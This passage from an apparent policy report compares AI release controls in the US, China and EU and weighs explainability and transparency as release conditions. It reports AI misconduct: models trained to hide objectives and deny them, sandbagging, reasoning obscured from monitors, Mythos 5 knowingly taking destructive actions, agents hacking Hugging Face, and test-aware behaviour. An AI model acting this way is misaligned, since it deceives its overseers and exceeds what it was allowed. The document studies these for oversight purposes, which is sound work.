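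The administration's role in early access is also disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organizations would get their strongest cybersecurity models first, through programs called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In mid-July the administration began dictating those choices, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official again denied that the administration approves releases. The June order provided for developers and officials to select trusted partners together, but it left open who would decide if they disagreed.

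### The unpublished framework

An official said the framework, due on August 1, was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4, five senators asked the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*).

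The framework was still secret on October 13. That day Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It is unclear whether the administration has published or changed the framework since.

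Some of this secrecy is justified, because if the government published its tests of hacking ability, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which skills officials consider most dangerous. But the government could explain the procedure without revealing the tests, including who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a developer can contest it. Altman said the process should be "understandable, fair and quick," but the first two are hard to judge while the framework is unpublished.

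### The bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Warner said he would keep pushing it, but he expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections.

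It is unclear from the title whether the bill contained a veto. An earlier Warner bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, did not contain one. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) said the bill would create a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to register their models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. But they would not need the government's approval or have to fix the problems the NSA found. The law firm King & Spalding calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime."

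In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework would have licensed AI companies, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part. The bill makes testing a condition of release but does not require the system to pass.

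Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, a few days after the June executive order, according to ArcaMax. They wanted comments before introducing a bill. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Its sponsors' press release, on Capitol Releases, describes uniform transparency and safety standards that would apply to a handful of companies, depending on how much they spend on AI research and development. The act is therefore largely entity-based regulation. Its power to suspend a model is not a veto over release.

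Two other bills deal with emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act contains the Homeland Security shutdown power. Senator John Kennedy tried to advance the other, his AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent in September. Another senator's objection blocked it, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. A shutdown power may be valuable, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

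Only the draft that a group of senators was negotiating in September would clearly create a veto. According to Stan, it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, which could include California's SB 53. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

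### China's security assessment and filing

China's rules come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot.

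Officials examine a provider's filing and can test the model before they add it to a public list. Companies wait for this listing before they open their services, although the process is formally a filing and not a license application. Baidu, for example, introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group of users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only on August 31, when the first companies received clearance. A company that builds an application on a listed model goes through a lighter registration.

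The conditions are unusually concrete. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, from political content the state forbids to discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers. Providers must draw up at least 2,000 test questions and check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90 percent of which must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The 5 percent limit penalizes developers for making a model too cautious. Providers must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable.

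The controls rely heavily on disclosure, mostly to the state. The algorithm filing describes how the system works, and inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data and algorithm. The Measures also call on providers to make their services more transparent. Explainability has only a minor role, because none of this tests whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are the real ones. Some conditions concern the company's conduct, such as handling complaints and having staff monitor content.

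This is conditional approval in substance because an outside authority decides before release, the developer can read the conditions, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. By the end of 2024 the CAC had listed 302 services. The process can evidently handle hundreds of applications, but it is hard to judge how strict it is without a count of refusals.

The Chinese system has two limits as a template for frontier safety. Many of its tests concern what a chatbot may say, and a model could do well on them while being very good at writing cyberattacks. The rules also apply to public services inside mainland China, so a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for users abroad appears to fall largely outside them, as does a company that only uses its model internally.

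### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024. It treats general-purpose models separately from AI systems built for particular uses, and a developer can release a general-purpose model without anyone's permission.

Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties cover both disclosure and company conduct, but before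 release the developer judges for itself whether it has met them.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties after a model's release by demanding information, evaluating the model and, under Article 93, requesting that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European rules for general-purpose models don't require approval before release, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the Commission seeks its withdrawal.

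High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must go through a conformity assessment before sale. For most of the uses on the Act's list, developers self-certify by carrying out the assessment themselves. Some systems need an assessment by an outside organization called a notified body. These include certain biometric systems, when the developer has not fully applied the official European standards, and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. A notified body is often a private company that a national authority has authorized to certify products under public rules. The developer cannot sell these systems without the notified body's certificate. This approval is provisional because the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it.

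The high-risk rules are also the only ones discussed here with all three kinds of condition. A system must be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output, which is a modest explainability condition. The developer must supply instructions and technical documentation, and it must run a quality management system covering how it designs, tests and monitors its products. But these conditions apply only to particular uses, so a frontier model offered as a general assistant does not need a certificate.

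The high-risk rules will also take effect later than the Act first provided. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

### The regimes compared

| Control | Who decides on release | Conditions | Legal force | Explainability, disclosure or conduct | Conditional approval? |
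|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 | The developer | None in the order; framework secret as of October 13, 2026 | Voluntary | None in the order | No |
| US: export controls of June 12 | Commerce Department | Unknown | Binding, after release | Unclear; Anthropic made promises about its conduct | In part: a veto without known conditions |
| US: GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, under government pressure | Unknown | None | Unknown | Not in law |
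| China: public AI services | Cyberspace Administration | Public tests of answers and training data | Binding | Disclosure to the state; some conduct | Yes |
| EU: general-purpose models | The developer | Documentation, plus risk and security duties for the largest models | Binding duties; withdrawal possible after release | Disclosure and conduct | No |
| EU: high-risk systems needing a certificate | Notified body | Technical and management requirements | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | All three | Yes, for particular uses |

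## Explainability as a condition of release

Neither the United States nor China nor the European Union makes the release of a frontier model depend on whether anyone can explain it. A legislature that wanted such a condition would first have to decide what the developer must explain, and to whom. "Explainability" covers at least three demands, each aimed at a different harm:

- Reasons for a decision. A person who loses out because of a model's output, such as a rejected borrower, learns why. This helps people correct errors and challenge unfair treatment.
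- Evidence from the model's internals. Researchers examine the calculations inside a model for signs of what it knows and what it is aiming at. They might find that it can help design a weapon although it did badly on tests of that skill, or that it quietly favors one country when it gives policy advice. The purpose is to prevent deception, sabotage and the release of hidden dangerous abilities.
- Faithful written reasoning. Frontier models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the text reflects how the model really reaches its answer, a monitor (a person or another AI system) can read it and stop a harmful action in time.

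A model can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A hiring model could give accurate reasons for every rejection and still have an ability that its testers never found. If the law said only that models must be explainable, each developer could choose the interpretation that was easiest to meet.

### Credit refusals as a precedent

For decades, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were turned down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require these reasons to be specific and accurate. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to machine learning, saying that lenders may not use complex algorithms for credit decisions if this leaves them unable to give such reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *CFPB Circular 2022-03* that the duty holds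 even when the lender cannot tell why its model rejected an applicant.

The law doesn't prescribe a method of explanation or ban any type of model, but a lender that can't explain its model's refusals has to use something else. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, April 2025) gives mortgage assessment as an example of a field where the opacity of AI models is a legal barrier to using them.

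The bureau withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on May 12, 2025. Lenders must still give reasons for refusals, because that duty comes from the act and the regulation. The bureau has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't affect this duty. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the bureau issued a new circular on May 5, 2026, under which lenders that use machine-learning models remain fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. If that report is right, the bureau has returned to its 2022 position.

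A lender can get reasons from a model it doesn't understand by changing one input at a time and seeing how the score moves. But the reasons depend on what value the lender changes each input to. Suppose a simple model gives 5 points for each year of credit history and 1 point for each $1,000 of income, and refuses an applicant with 2 years of history and an income of $40,000. The average applicant has 10 years and $60,000. Compared with that person, the applicant lost 40 points for history and 20 for income, so the main reason is a short credit history. The average successful applicant has 12 years and $100,000. Compared with that person, the applicant lost 50 points for history and 60 for income, so the main reason is low income. Both calculations are correct, so a regulator that wants accurate reasons has to say which comparison to use. A complex model adds more such choices.

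Lenders can also give inaccurate reasons when they choose from a standard list. In September 2023 the CFPB (2023) addressed lenders that rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons is the real one. The law requires accurate reasons, so lenders can't simply choose the closest item on the list.

The reasons given for individual refusals reveal little about discrimination across many applicants. Applicants see only their own refusals, and the stated reason may be true every time even if the model turns down one group far more often than another. This limit matters more under the amended Regulation B, which removes the "effects test" that let people challenge a lending practice for its unequal results without proving intent.

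The credit rule works partly because it covers a narrow question. The model makes one kind of decision from a fixed set of facts about the applicant, so the lender can name the facts that counted. No comparable list of facts exists for a general assistant that writes software, gives medical advice and browses the internet. The duty also falls on the lender after a refusal, not on the developer before a release. A regulator could adapt the rule for models that companies sell for lending or hiring by requiring the developer to supply whatever its customers need to give accurate reasons. The rule would do very little against the theft of a model or a cyberattack.

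### What a pass mark would look like

For evidence from a model's internals, the difficulty is to write a requirement that a developer can clearly pass or fail. One approach is to plant flaws on purpose and see whether auditors find them. It could work as follows:

1. A team that answers to the regulator makes 100 copies of the candidate model. It trains a flaw into 50 of them, such as a habit of concealing failed work, and gives the other 50 a similar amount of harmless training.
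2. Auditors who don't know which copies have flaws examine all 100. For each copy they either describe a specific flaw or report that they found none.
3. The regulator works out the detection rate, which is the share of planted flaws that the auditors described correctly, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless copies in which they reported a flaw.
4. If the auditors reach the pass mark, say 80 percent detection with no more than 10 percent false alarms, they use the same methods on the unaltered model, and the regulator takes their findings into account.

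The pass mark in this design measures how well people can examine the model, not how safe it is. A developer could fail because its model is too opaque, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it, and the final step could reveal a serious flaw in a model that had passed. A release condition would therefore need both the pass mark and the final step.

Even a test with 100 copies measures the auditors' accuracy only roughly. If they find 40 of the 50 flaws, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 66 and 90 percent. For the regulator to be 95 percent confident that the rate is at least 80 percent, they would have to find at least 45. For it to be equally confident that the false alarm rate is no higher than 10 percent, they could raise at most one false alarm on the 50 harmless copies. The law would have to say whether the pass mark applies to the observed score or to the true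 rate that can be inferred from it with a set level of confidence.

The limit on false alarms matters as much as the detection rate. Auditors who are allowed to list dozens of suspected flaws will find many of the planted ones by luck, and a regulator that acted on every suspicion would refuse to approve many safe models.

### What the audit experiments found

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known human version of this exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Amodei, whose company took part in the work, described such an exercise as practical experience and noted that some of the successful teams had made good use of interpretability tools. Four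 teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, since three successes in four are compatible with a true rate of 20 percent or of 99 percent.

Human contests are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take the test again. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the teams with AI agents that investigated the same model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some versions flattered every user, some gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and some subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a more effective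 method for half of each group.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any of the ten was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which makes more than 11,000 investigations. Some of the results were:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
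|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many answers that the tool begins and the model completes | 51.6% |
| Chat, and reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, and adjustments to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

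The three best tools work without any access to the model's internals. They use a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts, and without it the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or adjust the model's internals did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on similar models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. One reason Sheshadri and colleagues found is that the tools' output is noisy, so the agent pursued false leads and neglected questions that would have worked. The agent also sometimes saw the right evidence but failed to interpret it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool correctly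 pointed to features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

Internal evidence helped a lot in a few cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to particular laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that often match recognizable concepts, and in 14 when it had a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two outside tools. The researchers had also used this model while developing their tools, which may have inflated all of these results.

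An earlier experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025) points the other way. It tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and outside access to the models was not enough. A regulator would most want internal evidence to reveal this kind of hidden ability.

No set of tools in AuditBench would have met an 80 percent pass mark across all the models. The best one did so only on models trained on documents, where it found 82 to 87 percent of the planted behaviors. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the average was 22.2 percent. AuditBench also gives no false alarm rate, because every model had a planted behavior and the agent always had to make ten guesses. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might well do better, but a regulator would also be examining much more capable models than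 Llama 3.3.

### Planted and natural flaws

Auditors who find planted flaws may still miss flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behavior into their models directly, with little other training. Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that such narrow training changes a small, easily read part of a model's internals. A flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Researchers can also plant only the kinds of flaws they have thought of. Auditors in these experiments know there is something to find, so they keep looking when an auditor of a real model might stop.

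The results show that how easily a flaw is found depends heavily on how the model acquired it. Average success ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviors and differed only in training. Nobody knows which group, if either, resembles a frontier model with a natural flaw. Some natural flaws could be easier to find, because a model may acquire a flaw without also learning to deny it.

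This uncertainty affects how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and its auditors met the pass mark by detecting 80 percent of flaws with a 10 percent false alarm rate. If those rates hold for the new model and the auditors find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2 percent. If they detect only 40 percent of natural flaws, with the same false alarm rate, it falls only to about 7 percent. The regulator would not know which figure is right.

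Auditors' tests would be more realistic if they included flaws that arose naturally as well as planted ones. Developers sometimes discover late in training, or after release, that a model has developed a flaw they didn't intend. If they kept copies of those models and gave them to the regulator in confidence, the regulator could use them in tests alongside models with planted flaws. There might not be many, and auditors would soon recognize the well-known ones, but the results would show whether auditors who find planted flaws also tend to find natural ones.

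### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Written reasoning is much easier to examine than a model's internals, and it has practical value now. After the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident, in which AI agents acted without authorization, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Such monitoring only works if the written reasoning is faithful to the model's actual reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can fail. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words describe something else. Or the wording may carry information that a human reader can't see.

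Each failure needs its own test. To catch justifications made up after the fact, testers add a hint to a question and see whether it changes the model's answer. If it does, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. If hints change the answers to 200 questions and the model mentions them in 120, it scores 60 percent. To learn whether the model depends on its written reasoning, testers alter that reasoning partway through and check whether performance suffers as expected. To look for hidden information, they reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, it was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader couldn't see.

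*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that a model's measured faithfulness on such tests depends on where and how testers deliver the hints. A pass mark would therefore have to specify where the hints are placed or average over many placements. Otherwise, a developer could choose the placement that gave the best score.

The latest reports suggest that written reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight at some companies. In September 2026, OpenAI called off one release under the Astra name but released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and said that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. The model was also much better than its predecessors at controlling its reasoning, that is, shaping or obscuring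 the text when it has information that it is being monitored. A model would probably need this control to mislead a monitor on purpose, though having it doesn't prove that the model's reasoning is unfaithful.

Results at other companies are mixed. Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better at controlling its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models, but that its reasoning remained legible and informative. According to Davies and Bearman, none of the three companies reports results from a full set of faithfulness tests, and those that report on faithfulness measure it differently. A regulator therefore couldn't yet hold them to a common pass mark.

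A condition based on written reasoning also assumes that the model needs to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks. OpenAI has not confirmed news reports that GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. A model that wrote a few accurate sentences about its reasoning and did the rest internally could score well on faithfulness. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning and enough information about the model's design to judge whether it needs to write out its reasoning for hard tasks.

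The regulator could also measure how much a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect harmful behavior. Testers would run the monitor twice, first showing it only the model's actions and then showing it the reasoning as well. If the monitor caught 60 percent of the harmful acts without the reasoning and 85 percent with it, the reasoning would have raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already publish comparisons of this kind, although their tasks and methods differ. This measure is closer to what a regulator needs to know, because the regulator can approve a model with imperfect reasoning if the monitor still catches nearly all harmful acts.

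### Interpretability in recent release decisions

Anthropic has used interpretability in several pre-release assessments. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the general public, researchers looked for internal features associated with ideas such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion," according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. The companion summary *Overview* describes the surprising finding that positive emotions inside the model made it act more impulsively. Behavioral tests could have shown that the model was impulsive, but probably not why.

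The June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 was more worrying. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reported that its analysis of the model's internals indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Teaching a model the rules won't help much if it already knows them. Anthropic released the model anyway, having judged its overall behavior roughly comparable to an earlier model's.

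By November, Anthropic was examining its models' internals on a larger scale. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected a state of the model, such as the belief that it was in a test, to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored at least 6 for awareness of being in a test, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

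This is a strong argument for looking inside models, because it casts doubt on ordinary test results. But the writer also points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. It would be much worse if the model behaved better when it suspected a test than if it only became more cautious about answering. The 43 percent figure also depends on an AI model's judgment, and checking that judgment against planted examples with known answers would show how often it is right.

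Cases in which explainability evidence decided a release are hard to find. When Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, its *System Card* (2026) attributed the change to models' behavior in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment call, without saying in advance what result would cross a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but a regulator would still need a stated threshold.

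### The argument for the condition

Amodei's essay is the best-known argument for understanding models before they become much more powerful. He argues that programmers specify what an ordinary program does, but developers only set the conditions for training an AI model and then see what emerges. They therefore can't say precisely why a model does what it does, or rule out that it has learned to deceive people. Observing its behavior isn't enough to rule out deception, since a deceptive model would behave well when it expected someone to check. Not understanding models also makes misuse hard to prevent, because developers can find ways around their safeguards only by trying them. If developers could see what knowledge a model contains, they might be able to block whole classes of attack.

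He expected systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing of how they work. He hoped for a kind of brain scan of a model that would find most serious problems, and bet that it would be possible within five to ten years. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists also compares how fast capabilities and interpretability are advancing, and warns that the gap will put policymakers in a difficult position.

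A release condition would act on both sides of that race, because it could hold back models that nobody understands and would give companies a commercial reason to pay for research they now underfund. Amodei had to urge Anthropic's rivals to put more money into interpretability, but they wouldn't need urging if their next product depended on it. GPT-6 Astra also suggests that bad publicity is not enough. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released the model despite the scrutiny its admission about the model's reasoning had attracted.

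But Amodei did not propose making release depend on explainability. He argued in 2025 that it made no sense to require scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies. He preferred to have them disclose how they used interpretability. The government veto he has since supported concerns particular dangers, so a model could pass without anyone being able to explain it.

Progress since then has been uneven. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model and suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Researchers could trace a few chains of reasoning by hand, such as a model going from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. By late 2026 Anthropic was routinely using evidence from inside the model throughout a whole audit. Its goal in 2025 was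 for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. AuditBench's results from February 2026 were well short of that, even allowing for the small size of the model that did the investigating.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that an explanation can be convincing and false. In AuditBench, adjusting models' internals to make them more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time. Such false admissions might lead a regulator to refuse a safe model, and a fluent but false account of good intentions might persuade it to approve a dangerous one. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

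The best reply is to judge an explanation by what it predicts. If auditors think they know why a model refuses some requests, they should be able to predict which new requests it will refuse. Mayne and colleagues, working from outside the companies, tested 18 frontier models and concluded that the models' explanations of themselves help people predict their behavior. A regulator could require explanations to improve such predictions by a minimum amount, though it would learn only about the situations it thought to test.

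A pass mark also gives developers a target to train for. If approval depended on finding planted flaws, a developer might make its model easy to examine in just the ways the benchmark rewards. The danger is greater with written reasoning. Davies and Bearman cite research showing that a model penalized in training for particular content in its chain of thought may learn to hide its intentions while behaving as before. A rule that refused models with alarming reasoning could therefore be worse than no rule, because it could produce models that behave the same way but no longer reveal it in their reasoning.

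Regulators can reduce this problem by keeping the planted flaws secret, changing them for each model, and forbidding developers to train directly on the content of the reasoning they submit. Davies and Bearman want faithfulness scores from before and after the later stages of training, so that a sudden change would be visible. They also avoid prescribing particular tests, partly to limit gaming. These measures do not remove the incentive to game the tests, and a developer that took the same secret test many times would gradually learn what was in it.

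A law could also lock developers into an immature method. In April 2025 sparse autoencoders were among the most promising tools in interpretability, and Amodei's essay gives them a large part in its history of the field. Ten months later AuditBench found that they provided little benefit on any type of model, despite a few successes. If Congress had required developers to use them, companies would have been spending money on a weak tool while better ones appeared. Credit law avoids this problem because it requires lenders to give accurate reasons but lets them choose the method. A regulator of frontier models could likewise require a certain detection rate and accept any method that achieved it. It could also revise that rate as the research improves, as Carpenter and Ezell say the FDA's standards developed along with experimental methods.

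The hardest objection to requiring explainability is that it would block safe models that nobody can explain. If no developer can meet the condition, it amounts to a ban on new models, and every safe one is wrongly refused. Amodei estimated in 2025 that a dependable "brain scan" of a model's internal workings was five to ten years away, so a rule requiring one might have stopped releases until some time between 2030 and 2035. Drug regulators can approve a drug without a full explanation of how it works. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970 because trials showed what it did to patients, and scientists still don't fully agree on how it works.

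The comparison with lithium is limited because a drug can't recognize a clinical trial and behave differently in it. If 43 percent of a model's audit shows signs that the model is responding to the test, behavioral evidence is weaker for that model than for a drug. This supports asking for some evidence about the internal workings of the most capable models, but not refusing every model that lacks a full explanation.

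A regulator could instead treat explainability as one of several routes to approval. A developer might show that its model isn't capable of serious harm, so the model's goals would matter little. Or it might run the model only on its own machines, with limits on what the model can do and a monitor shown to catch harmful actions. A developer that met the pass mark for evidence from inside the model could face fewer restrictions. Companies would choose the cheapest route, so many would never use explainability. But showing that a model can't do serious harm gets harder as models improve, and a company that publishes its model's weights can't closely monitor how the model is used. Explainability would then be required mainly for powerful models that other safeguards can't contain.

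*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* similarly argues that neither studying a model's internals nor testing its behavior is highly reliable, and that interpretability is best used as one part of a portfolio. On this view, a regulator should judge internal evidence by what it adds to behavioral tests. For example, if behavioral tests miss 30 percent of dangerous models and examining internals misses 60 percent, the two together miss only 18 percent, provided they fail independently. But if examining internals catches only models that the behavioral tests already catch, the two together still miss 30 percent. A method that finds few flaws can therefore be worth including in the approval process if the other tests miss those flaws.

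## Transparency as a condition of release

A transparency condition is easier to meet than an explainability condition, because the developer only has to report what it knows, even if it can't explain the model. For example, OpenAI's admission about GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was transparent but didn't make the reasoning easier to follow. The regulator may also learn less from a transparency condition, since a developer that never looked for a problem can truthfully report that it found none.

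### What to disclose, and to whom

The most useful disclosures concern the developer's safety policy, the model's training, its test results, and incidents in which it caused or nearly caused harm. Outside researchers and journalists can find mistakes in whatever a company publishes, but attackers and rivals can read it too. A regulator can keep secrets and compel answers, though it may not have enough staff to read what it receives. An auditor can spend weeks inside one company, but often depends on that company for access or money. One way to divide the information among them is this:

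| | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Text with limited redactions | Full text | Full text, and records showing whether staff follow it |
| Training | Main data sources and approximate compute | Exact compute, data sources and known problems | Records of the training run |
| Test results | Scores, pass marks and an outline of the methods | All results, including failures | Raw transcripts, and the means to repeat the tests |
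| Incidents | Number, type and severity | A full account within days | Logs, and how the company searched for incidents |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

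- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year;
- publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, giving its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments;
- send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

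A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage through, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

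The law specifies little about what the disclosures must contain. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that a developer would meet the transparency report requirement if its system cards, the long documents that accompany new models, already include the required information.

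SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law now mainly covers employees who handle the risk of critical incidents as part of their job, so an engineer in another department who noticed a false statement might not be protected.

The law's best-known test so far came when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the hack didn't meet the threshold for a report. Most of the law's incident categories require an injury or a catastrophe. Another covers models that deceive their developers, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. AI agents can therefore break into another company's systems without their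 developer having to report it. It is unclear whether California has fined anyone under the law.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as that law and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the act does not protect whistleblowers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules.

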